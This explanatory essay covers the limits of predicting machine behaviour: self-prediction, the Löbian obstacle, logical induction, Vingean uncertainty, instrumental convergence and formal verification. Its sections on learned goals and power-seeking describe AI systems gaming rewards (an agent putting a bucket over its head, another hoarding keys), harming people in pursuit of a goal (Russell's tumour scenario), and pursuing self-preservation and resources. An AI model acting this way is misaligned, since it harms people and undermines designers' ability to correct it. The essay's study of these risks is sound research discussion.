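People's reactions to a prediction can make more than one prediction correct. If enough depositors withdraw their money whenever a bank's forecasting program predicts a collapse, and leave it there otherwise, then both "collapse" and "no collapse" can come true. The choice of which to announce helps determine what happens, so the designers could learn little from the program's accuracy about how well it models banks.

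### Machines that predict themselves

A machine that predicts its own behaviour always has access to the prediction. This is sometimes harmless, since a program can output a prediction that it will print 7 and then print 7. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) asked whether "deciders", which for him include thermostats, dogs and people, can know their decisions before making them.

He first applied the halting problem to show that no general method can determine whether a decider will ever reach a decision. Real deciders have deadlines, so he then counted a failure to answer by the deadline as a "no" and used the time hierarchy theorem to show that any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider it predicts.

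Lloyd's proof shows only that it is sometimes impossible to "short cut the decision making process" and sometimes less efficient to simulate yourself than to be yourself, but he concluded that both are always true. His appendix contains a counterexample. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu at length, felt that anything was possible, and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife had a shortcut, since she knew every time what he would order, and Lloyd's using it too is consistent with his theorem. A program that keeps a log of its own decisions could often predict the next one in the same way.

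Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, derived a limit on self-prediction that doesn't depend on computing time. He describes a device by two functions of *u*, the entire history of the universe. *X*(*u*) is how somebody sets up the device, including the question they ask it. *Y*(*u*) is the device's answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no. The device can infer a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, there is a setting such that the device correctly answers "does the quantity have this value?" in every possible history with that setting.

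The quantity −*Y*(*u*) is +1 exactly when the device answers no. To answer "is this quantity +1?" correctly, the device would need *Y*(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*), which is impossible because neither +1 nor −1 equals its own negative. So every device has at least one question that it can't answer reliably. This remains true even if somebody programs the correct answer into the device beforehand, or if the device answers only after the event.

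Wolpert says that this makes the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrong "in a limited sense". Laplace had imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future from complete knowledge of the present. In Wolpert's example, somebody takes all the states of the universe in which a computer's display shows "yes", and uses the laws of physics to work out what those states become an hour later. They then ask the computer whether the universe will be outside that set in an hour. This question about the future of the universe is equivalent to asking whether the display will show something other than "yes". *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), a later review of such devices, describes the proofs as extensions of Epimenides' paradox, in which a Cretan says that all Cretans are liars.

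Wolpert also proved that for every quantity there is some device that can infer it. A second device can therefore answer the question that the first cannot. Designers are in the position of the second device, as long as their answers don't change what the machine does.

An agent may also need to work out how far ahead its own forecasts are reliable. In a December 2025 preprint, Ganguly argues that no agent that reasons by consistent, computable rules can calculate its own prediction horizon for every chaotic environment. To do so, the agent would have to prove that its forecasts stay accurate from every starting state up to some time and no further. Ganguly connects this limit with the halting problem and with Gödel's theorem that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency.

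Ganguly only sketches the argument. He asserts the connection with the halting problem without constructing the environments that would establish it, and he doesn't claim a new incompleteness result. Even if the proposition is correct, it is about all chaotic environments at once, so an agent that plays pinball on one familiar table could still estimate its horizon with the standard formula or by comparing its old forecasts with where the ball went.

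### When the designer is a machine

An AI system that writes its own replacement is a designer too. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out that such a system can't check in advance what its successor would do in every situation. If it could, it would already know all the successor's actions, and the successor wouldn't be any smarter. The system needs a more general argument. An obvious one is that its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too.

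A system that insists on proof can't use this argument. Suppose it works within a theory *T*, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved the following theorem about any statement *S*:

If *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* proves *S*.

One might expect *T* to vouch for its own proofs of any statement at all, but it can do so only for statements it proves anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's result about consistency:

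1. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true".
2. Add "*S* is false" to *T* as an extra axiom, and call the new theory *T*′. From the extra axiom and the statement in step 1, *T*′ proves that *T* does not prove *S*.
3. *T*′ contains a contradiction exactly if *T* proves *S*. So *T*′ has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. So *T*′ is inconsistent, which means that *T* proves *S*.

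An agent that acts only when it has proved in *T* that the action is safe wants to approve a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can prove that if the successor takes action *a*, then *T* proves that *a* is safe. To conclude that *a* is safe, it also needs "if *T* proves that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can already prove that *a* is safe. So it would have to check the successor's possible actions one by one, which is the work it wanted to avoid.

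Adding a theory's trust in its own proofs as an axiom doesn't help. If a theory proved that everything it proves is true, it would prove in particular that if it proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1, and it would be useless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). One partial remedy is to give each successor a slightly weaker theory. The weakest theory, *T*₀, is ordinary arithmetic. *T*₁ is *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, *T*₂ adds the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₃ can approve a successor that uses *T*₂, and approvals can continue down to *T*₀, so the process stops after three replacements. Starting with a stronger theory only delays this, and each new agent can prove less than the one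 that built it.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discuss Fallenstein's trick for letting every agent use the same theory. Roughly, the theory contains an unspecified whole number κ. Each agent proves that nothing will go wrong for κ more steps, and treats its successor's proofs as good for one step fewer. The theory doesn't get weaker, but the guarantee covers an unspecified number of steps.

An agent can also fail by trusting its future versions too much. Fallenstein and Soares described this problem, the *procrastination paradox*, in another paper from 2014. An agent has to press a button on some day, and it doesn't matter which. It may leave the job to tomorrow's version of itself if it can prove that tomorrow's version will make sure the job gets done. If every version could trust the next one's reasoning completely, Monday's agent would leave the job to Tuesday's, Tuesday's to Wednesday's,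 and so on, and none would ever press the button. A known last day solves this, because the final version has no later version to leave the job to. Designers who know the last day also know how long a ladder of theories they need.

People routinely approve new software without proving that their own reasoning is sound, which raises the question of how much the obstacle matters. Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the same difficulties appear in early attempts to reason with probabilities, though they grant that the obstacle may look like a quirk of formal logic. An agent can also sometimes approve a successor without trusting its reasoning. If the successor can act only by opening a valve, for example, the agent needs to prove only that the valve can't open beyond a safe limit.

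### A market in unproved statements

A designer who can't prove what a machine will do may still want to estimate how likely a given behaviour is. Ordinary probability theory is awkward for this because it assumes that people know every logical consequence of what they know, so it can't represent the uncertainty of a designer who only lacks the result of an unfinished calculation. Soares and Fallenstein listed this kind of uncertainty as an open problem in 2014.

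*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, proposed an imaginary market as an answer. A share in a statement, such as "this program halts", pays $1 if the statement is true. A price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Each day a theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements, the market sets new prices, and traders buy and sell. Every trader is a program that can work out its orders reasonably quickly.

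A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. These are the losses and gains its holdings would bring under any way of settling the open statements that is consistent with what the theorem prover has shown so far. The market is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can exploit it. Suppose shares in "this program halts" and "this program never halts" both cost 60 cents. A trader can sell one of each for $1.20, and will later have to pay out exactly $1. If such mispricing continued forever, the trader could earn 20 cents a day without risk. So the prices of a statement and its opposite have to approach a total of $1.

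Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run such a market. Their algorithm simulates more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines their orders. It then looks for prices at which the combined orders make almost no profit, whatever turns out to be true. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist, as it did for the navigation app's correct announcement. The theorem applies because the rules require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices.

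The market can forecast computations that nobody has time to run. Suppose somebody can quickly write down an endless list of programs that all halt, though some take absurdly long. As *n* grows, the price of "program *n* halts" on day *n* approaches $1, even if running program *n* would take far more than *n* days. If no quick trader can tell the distant cells in the middle column of Rule 30 from coin tosses, the price of "this cell is black" approaches 50 cents.

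The market also learns to treat its own later prices as reliable. In the long run, if it prices a share today on the condition that the share will cost more than 90 cents at some later date, that price is about 90 cents or more. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't involve the market proving that its later prices are right.

Even a statement related to the contrarian lamp has a sensible price. Take "today's price for this share is below 50 cents". At 40 cents the statement is true, so buyers make money, and at 60 cents it is false, so sellers do. Over time the price approaches 50 cents. The statement is still true or false each day, depending on whether the price is below 50 cents. But a trader whose orders vary continuously with the price can't make unlimited money from the tiny differences between the price and 50 cents.

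All these guarantees hold only in the limit, after an unspecified number of days. If somebody replaced the market's prices for the first million days with nonsense, the market would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited amount of money in that time. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. The theory shows that reasonable probabilities for unfinished computations can exist, but it doesn't guarantee that a designer who has to decide about one machine next week will have a reasonable probability by then.

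## Predicting a machine more capable than its designer

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge never wrote the story he considered the important one, about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge thought every writer who imagines an intelligence greater than our own has this problem. A writer can easily say that a character is a genius, but has to think of a brilliant plan in order to show one.

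*Vinge's principle* holds that nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Deep Blue played better than its programmers, so they couldn't always have predicted its moves by their own judgement.

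### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presented the principle as a theorem about superintelligence. He argued that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a superintelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
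3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

He repeated the proof unchanged in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

The proof has to suppose that the person can predict every decision, because step 3 wouldn't follow if they could predict only most of them. So it shows only that the person will get at least one decision wrong. The journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* makes this clear in its subtitle, "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent". The proof doesn't show how many decisions the person will miss, or which ones. Even a beginner could predict Deep Blue's move when only one was legal. But a single miss can matter a lot, since a club player may guess most of a grandmaster's moves and still lose because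 of one they didn't foresee.

Step 3 fails if the person has help from a machine. The developers of the chess program Stockfish can predict its moves by running the same version on a second computer, and they could win tournaments by cheating with those moves. This wouldn't make them better chess players, because the second computer would be choosing the moves. The definition compares a superintelligence only with people, so a person with a machine can match one without contradicting it. Predicting a superintelligence this way may be impractical, because the copy needs as many steps as the original and the same starting state and inputs, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

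Yampolskiy concedes that statistical predictions can be better than chance, and that people can typically foresee an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse descriptions of cellular automata as a practical example of prediction without the details. But he concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, which doesn't follow from the proof. To be sure that a machine is harmless, a designer needs to know that each of its actions will be harmless, but not what each action will be. For example, somebody might prove that all of Stockfish's future moves will be legal, even though nobody can name them all in advance.

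### Attempts to strengthen the proof

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* reworks the proof for agents that learn from rewards. To act well in a complicated environment, an agent needs a good model of it, so a more intelligent agent has a better model. A less intelligent predictor would have to use its worse model to work out what the better one implies, which the paper treats as a contradiction. This version has the advantage of implying that prediction gets steadily harder as machines become more intelligent, instead of failing only at superintelligence.

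But a model can be better overall without being better on every point. A patient knows much less about medicines than a pharmacist, yet can predict which one the pharmacist will hand over because the patient has read the prescription. Similarly, designers who know little about a machine's environment may know a lot about the machine. They might also make up for a worse model with a simpler or faster method. The paper responds that training pushes the more intelligent agent towards simplicity and speed too, which makes such a shortcut less likely but not logically impossible.

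Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start instead from deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against an action. In their view, no intelligent system can be certain what its deliberation will conclude before it has finished deliberating. Suppose designers had a fairly simple algorithm that could prove an AI system would never choose anything harmful. A sufficiently intelligent system could run the algorithm on itself and learn the result of its deliberation before finishing it. They think this is impossible, so they conclude that no such algorithm can exist.

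However, the algorithm would reveal only that the result will be harmless. A cook can know beforehand that she won't poison her guests and still have to deliberate about whether to serve fish or lentils. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that people often predict their own choices with high probability, so their argument does not rule out probabilistic predictions. They reply that the stakes are too high to rely on predictions that are merely plausible, and that designers would need predictions with provable margins of error. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum know of no reliable method for making such predictions about these systems.

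### Knowing who will win but not how

Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew that it searched well for moves that led to a win. This is an example of *Vingean uncertainty*, in which someone is unsure of a more capable agent's actions but fairly sure of the outcome.

The Elo formula for chess ratings gives the stronger player's expected score as 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is that player's rating lead. For a lead of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

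| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

A player who faces a much stronger opponent can expect to lose almost every game without knowing any of the moves in advance. If the opponent makes 40 moves in a game and has 30 legal choices each time, there are 30^40, or about 10^59, possible sequences of choices. As the opponent improves, the player can be more certain of losing but will probably predict fewer of the moves.

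This certainty comes from the gap in strength between the players. Two superhuman programs with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.50, and their designers can't predict which will win a decisive game. Ratings are calculated from earlier games, so the formula can't be used to forecast results for a machine that has never played.

*Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue to show that the forecast of the result doesn't come from forecasts of the moves. Suppose that on every turn you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but you should expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play badly. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and your position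 is worse than you believed, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

RandomBlue also counts against Yampolskiy's suggested rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the agent and the predictor. Each of RandomBlue's moves is as surprising as Deep Blue's, although it plays much worse. For simple games, the rule overestimates surprise. People already know the best play in noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could do no better and would rarely surprise them.

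### Predicting from goals

Long before Deep Blue, the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to explain this kind of prediction. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three "stances" that the computer's opponent could take. From the *physical stance*, you predict the computer's reply from its physical state and the laws of nature, which would work in principle but take an absurd amount of calculation. From the *design stance*, you predict its reply by following its program and assuming that nothing breaks down. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict this way.

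That leaves the *intentional stance*, in which you treat the computer as a rational player and work out the best move given its goals and information. People do this with animals too. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without studying its brain. The calculation is the same whether you call what the computer has stored "beliefs" or "information", and Dennett was not claiming that chess computers really have beliefs and desires.

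He called such predictions "very precarious". You may be wrong about the computer's goals or information, several moves may be equally good, or you may be worse than the computer at finding the best move, which is Vinge's problem again. Outcome prediction avoids this last difficulty, because you don't have to find the best move if you can assume that the computer will find one that is good enough.

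But you still need to know the machine's goal, and the machine has to be competent at reaching it. Dennett pointed out that a design weakness can make such a prediction fail, and that nobody can foresee this from the intentional stance, which assumes the design is good.

In chess only the result matters, so predicting it is enough. Outside games, you also need to understand what the machine might do to achieve the result. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives every living person several tumours to test millions of compounds. Someone who predicted only that the system would look for a cure would have been right, but would not have warned people about the tumours.

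### When the goal was learned

According to *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), one way to predict a superintelligence's behaviour is to rely on its designers' competence. If they can make it stably pursue a particular goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and its intelligence will make it more resourceful in doing so. Deep Blue's programmers could predict its goal this way because they wrote its instructions for choosing moves. But designers of a neural network choose its training examples and rewards, and can't be sure what goal it will learn from them.

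Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. It may have learned to solve labyrinths or to prefer red, and either would produce the same behaviour during training. But a robot that prefers red might start painting the floor if it later gets hold of some red paint. Thorstad describes a real case in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys as well, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. A more capable agent with the same goal would have been better at collecting keys, so the forecast "it will open chests" would have been no more accurate.

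Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider the view that a machine's goal is a summary of what it tends to do. They object that predicting behaviour from the goal would then be circular, because you would have to know the behaviour first. This objection seems too strong, because people often infer goals from past behaviour and use them to predict behaviour in new situations. The inference fails when two possible goals have always led to the same behaviour, as they did for the robot in the labyrinth.

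Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot he describes as far from the best, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer is evidence that the model can recognise what people want, which the key-collecting agent couldn't do. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had the power to act, because training rewards chatbots for acceptable answers to such questions.

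### Options that nobody listed

A designer may know a machine's goal and still overlook some of the ways the machine could reach it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety, calls this *cognitive uncontainability*. Yampolskiy explains that it is strong if the machine knows facts that people don't and can use them in strategies that people wouldn't recognise beforehand as successful.

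A chess machine has little opportunity to act in ways its designer did not know were possible, because the rules determine every legal move. An observer may underestimate a move but can always find it on a list of legal moves. Nobody can write a similar list of the actions available to a machine that does scientific research or persuades people.

A machine doesn't have to be highly intelligent to find such an option. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent received rewards for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Yampolskiy, citing the online encyclopedia Arbital, likewise writes that an AI less competent than people overall may still be unpredictable if it searches among possibilities that people handle badly.

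How much a designer should worry depends on the domain. Human psychology is complicated, and people have often been surprised by the tricks that work on it. History also gives reason to worry, since nobody in the tenth century could have anticipated what people would be able to do in the twentieth, even though human brains had hardly changed. On the other hand, chemists understand ordinary reactions well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some of what an advanced AI might do. Such limits are reliable but leave many possibilities open, and a machine may still be able to persuade people to give it what it can't make.

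### Aims that many goals share

Bostrom thinks we can predict some of a machine's behaviour even if we know almost nothing about its final goal. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that certain intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, and acquiring more resources.

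The argument that a machine would seek resources is that advanced technology would let it turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. Even a machine whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could use more resources to check that it had made 32 good ones, and to keep checking as long as it had no better use for those resources. Bostrom expects this kind of prediction to become more useful as machines become more intelligent, because they will be more likely to recognise what would help them reach their goals. But he warns that it covers only which aims a machine will pursue, not what it will do to achieve them.

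Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather have the time. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible has no reason to build a business empire first.

Gallow tests the thesis by imagining an agent whose desires are chosen at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. In a one-off choice, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. In more complicated decisions, he finds biases towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping the agent's present desires, and towards actions that give it more choices later. He finds no such general bias towards survival or resources.

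The bias towards later choices is easy to derive in a simple case. Suppose one path leads only to outcome A, and another lets the agent choose later between B, C and D. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, A ranks first with probability one quarter, so the agent takes the second path with probability three quarters. Gathering resources often works like the second path, but it can use up time and close off other choices, as it would for the machine fetching milk.

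Designers don't choose goals at random, so these probabilities don't apply directly to a machine they have trained for a task. Gallow sets this concern aside for the sake of argument. But the thesis was attractive because it seemed to apply even when the designer didn't know the machine's goal, and random desires are a reasonable way to represent that ignorance.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between Bostrom's and Gallow's. He finds some truth in the claim that most goals favour power, but proves that no measure of power of this kind can rank all of an agent's options. For instance, if one path leads to A or B and another to C or D, we can't say which gives the agent more power without knowing something about what it wants. The prediction that an agent will seek power works better when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.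 If one path allowed a choice between 999 outcomes and the other led to only one, an agent with random goals would prefer the first path 999 times in 1,000. The thesis is therefore most predictive in extreme situations, where designers have the least experience to check it against.

Thorstad adds that an agent can pursue power without being willing to sacrifice everything else for it. He has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To predict that a machine would take power from humanity, you need to know both that power would be useful to it and how little it cares about everything it would have to sacrifice. The second depends on its final goals, and Bostrom had hoped to make the prediction without knowing them.

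### Whether more capable machines need more precise predictions

Bostrom observed that predicting a machine matters more as it becomes more powerful. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that the predictions must also become more precise to keep the machine equally safe. The machine's learned goal will probably differ a little from the one its designers intended. While the machine is weak, pursuing the learned goal also serves the intended one. A more capable machine can pursue the learned goal so far that the difference between the two goals matters more than their similarity.

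A made-up formula shows how this could work. Let *x* be how far the machine can push its goal, and *k* how far the goal departs from the intended one. Suppose the value to its designers is

*x* − *kx*²

If *k* is 0.01, a machine that reaches *x* = 10 produces a value of 10 − 1 = 9. One that reaches *x* = 1,000 produces 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000, which is worse than having no machine. The value is positive only if *k* is less than 1/*x*. The goal error must therefore be below 0.1 for the first machine and below 0.001 for the second, so designers have to predict the second machine's goal a hundred times more precisely.

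The paper also argues that the goal becomes harder to predict, because the values an agent assigns to actions depend on its model of the world, and a better model is harder to predict. This seems to confuse the goal with the agent's estimates of how to reach it. If engineers had made Deep Blue search deeper, it would have scored many positions differently, but its goal would still have been to win.

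The argument for greater precision is stronger, but it depends on *k* staying constant as *x* grows. If Thorstad is right that broader training makes a system's goals more accurate, *k* may shrink as the system becomes more capable. Nobody knows whether it would shrink fast enough. According to the paper, progress on safety might keep up with the growing difficulty, but nobody can count on it.

The argument also assumes that the machine keeps pursuing the same goal. If designers can stop the machine and correct its goal from time to time, their prediction only has to be good enough until the next correction. They can also limit *x* by restricting what the machine can affect. If it can never push its goal beyond *x* = 10, an error just below 0.1 is tolerable however intelligent it is. But the designers would have to be sure that the limit holds even if the machine tries something they never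 thought of.

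## Proving how a particular machine will behave

Designers who need to be sure that a machine will never exceed a limit can try to prove it. Rice's theorem rules out a method that answers such questions for every program, but proofs about individual programs are still possible. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a particular program or circuit meets a written specification.

To prove how a machine will behave, designers need a specification of what it should do and a mathematical model of how it works, for example of what each instruction does to the memory. They then prove that a machine that works as the model describes will always meet the specification.

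### A proof about a short loop

This program squares a whole number *n* using only addition:

```
total = 0
k = 0
while k < n:
    total = total + k + k + 1
    k = k + 1
```

The specification requires the program to stop with `total` equal to *n*² for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards. Running it with *n* = 5 gives 25, but nobody can try every *n*. A proof can cover them all with an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and still true after each round. Here the invariant is `total` = *k*².

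1. Before the loop starts, `total` and *k* are both 0, and 0 = 0².
2. Suppose `total` = *k*² at the start of a round. The round adds 2*k* + 1, which makes `total` equal to *k*² + 2*k* + 1 = (*k* + 1)². It then raises *k* by 1, so `total` = *k*² again.
3. Each round brings *k* one closer to *n*, so the loop stops after *n* rounds. At that point *k* = *n*, and `total` = *n*².

This proof uses a model in which numbers have no size limit. Suppose the real computer stores `total` in the 16-bit format that overflowed on Ariane 5, where the largest number is 32,767. The program then works for *n* = 181, whose square is 32,761, but fails for *n* = 182, whose square is 33,124. The proof is correct for the model but doesn't hold for the real computer. If the designer adds the size limit to the model, the proof works only if the specification restricts *n* to 181 or less.

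### An operating-system kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its program meets its specification. They worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one gives the effect of every request that a program can make, without explaining how the kernel achieves it. The second adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the kernel's actual code in the programming language C. They proved that each description does only what the one above it allows. It follows, among other things, that the kernel never crashes and never performs an unsafe operation.

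About 80% of the properties Klein and colleagues proved about their kernel concerned preserving invariants. Suppose a kernel keeps its waiting tasks in a list where each entry points to the next one and back to the previous one. The invariant is that these pointers always match, so if one entry points forward to another, the second points back to the first. To prove it, you have to check the code that changes the list and also show that no other code in the kernel overwrites a pointer. Klein and colleagues kept this work manageable by limiting how parts of the kernel could affect one another. They moved the software that operates devices out of the kernel, proved the result only for a single processor, and mostly prevented hardware signals from interrupting the kernel while it ran.

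The proof still took a lot of work. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that the proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C and is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of C it covers. People wrote the proof by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked every step. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including roughly 12 for verifying the kernel itself.

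Klein and colleagues claimed that "we can predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation". Their claim covers how the kernel responds to each request, but it can't be used to predict which requests the programs running on it will make. The proof also assumed that the hardware, the assembly code, the start-up code and the compiler were correct. (A compiler translates a program into the instructions that a processor carries out.) Klein, Andronick and colleagues later removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the translated kernel behaves as the C code specifies (*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*). The developers still test the kernel. According to the seL4 project's website, tests are useful for the parts that the proof assumes are correct.

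### Bugs in verified systems

Compilers are a good test of the value of proof because one verified compiler, CompCert, can be compared with many unverified ones. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing 11 compilers with randomly generated programs. They couldn't tell what a random program should print without running it, so they translated each program with several compilers and compared what the compiled versions printed. If one compiler's version printed something different from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug.

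The researchers reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert had bugs too, but in different places from the other compilers. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a number that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but CompCert's translation evaluated it as false. This bug and five like it were in the early stages of the compiler, which its developers had not verified. Two other bugs came from the model of the processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, which doesn't fit into the 16 bits available, because the model left out the limit. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction.

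CompCert's developers then extended the proof to cover more of the early stages. Yang and colleagues tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no more wrong translations. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in the middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, but they found none in CompCert's. This is good evidence that the proof prevented the kind of error it was meant to. However, the tests covered only part of the language, because the random programs contained no text strings, decimal fractions or functions that call themselves.

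In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reported 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which several computers work together over a network. Some of the bugs crashed servers, and others gave users wrong results. They traced the bugs to false assumptions that the verified parts relied on.

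The lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* explain where such assumptions come from. A verified program still relies on an unverified operating system to send its messages, and on the tool that checks its proof. The specification can also leave out a requirement. For example, if a customer's computer gets no reply to a payment request, it may send the request again. If the specification doesn't require each request to take effect at most once, a system that carries out both copies can still meet it.

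Ariane 5's engineers made the same kind of mistake when they left the flight path out of a specification. To write a proof, designers must at least state their assumptions, which gives them a list of things to test.

### Bounding a neural network's output

The people who verified seL4 could use the programmers' reasons for each line of code, but there are no such reasons for a neural network's weights, so its designers have to work directly with the arithmetic.

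Suppose a small network controls a fan. Its input *x* is a temperature reading from 0 to 3. Each of its two units multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant, and then replaces any negative result with zero, a step called ReLU. Before ReLU, the first unit computes *x* − 1 and the second computes 2 − *x*. The fan's speed is the sum of the two units' outputs. The designer wants to know that the speed never goes above 5, which would break the fan, and that the fan never stops.

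One method pushes the whole range of inputs through the network at once:

1. If *x* is between 0 and 3, then *x* − 1 is between −1 and 2. After ReLU, the first unit's result is between 0 and 2.
2. Similarly, 2 − *x* is between −1 and 2, so the second unit's result is also between 0 and 2.
3. The sum is therefore between 0 and 4.

So the speed can't exceed 5. A few subtractions prove this for infinitely many inputs, without running the network on any of them. But the method can't rule out a speed of 0, because it adds the two units' smallest results, even though no temperature produces both. The first unit gives 0 only if *x* is at most 1, and the second only if *x* is at least 2.

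The designer can get an exact answer by splitting the range at the points where a unit switches on or off. From 0 to 1, only the second unit is on, and the speed is 2 − *x*, which is between 1 and 2. From 1 to 2, both are on, and the speed is (*x* − 1) + (2 − *x*) = 1. From 2 to 3, only the first unit is on, and the speed is *x* − 1, which is between 1 and 2. The speed is therefore at least 1 across the whole range, so the fan never stops.

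In *No Certificate for Alignment*, a March preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Agarwal (2026) tried the first method on a trained network with 32 hidden units. The network was supposed to output at least 0.5 for every input in a certain square. The method proved this for boxes covering up to 49% of the square, but not for boxes covering 64% or more. For the whole square, it could show only that the output stays above about 0.0002. Agarwal blames the failure on the method's loose bounds. But she also reports that the network was right at only 95% of the points she checked, so the property may be false somewhere in the square, in which case no correct method could have proved it.

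### Why exact answers can take so long

Splitting into cases is easy with two units, but *n* units, each on or off, can produce up to 2^*n* cases. The networks in ACAS Xu, a standard test set, advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has 300 units and so up to 2^300 cases, far too many to check one by one. Many of these cases never occur, just as the fan's two units are never both off, but finding out which ones do occur is also hard.

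Agarwal starts from a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that the problem is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Here the question is whether any input makes the network break its specification, and you can check a proposed input by running the network once. As with P-completeness, every other problem in NP can easily be translated into an NP-complete one.

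One way to show this is to turn a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. The translation goes roughly as follows:

1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each letter, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.
2. For the condition above, add a unit that computes 1 − A − (1 − B) − C and replaces negative results with zero. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit gives 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds.
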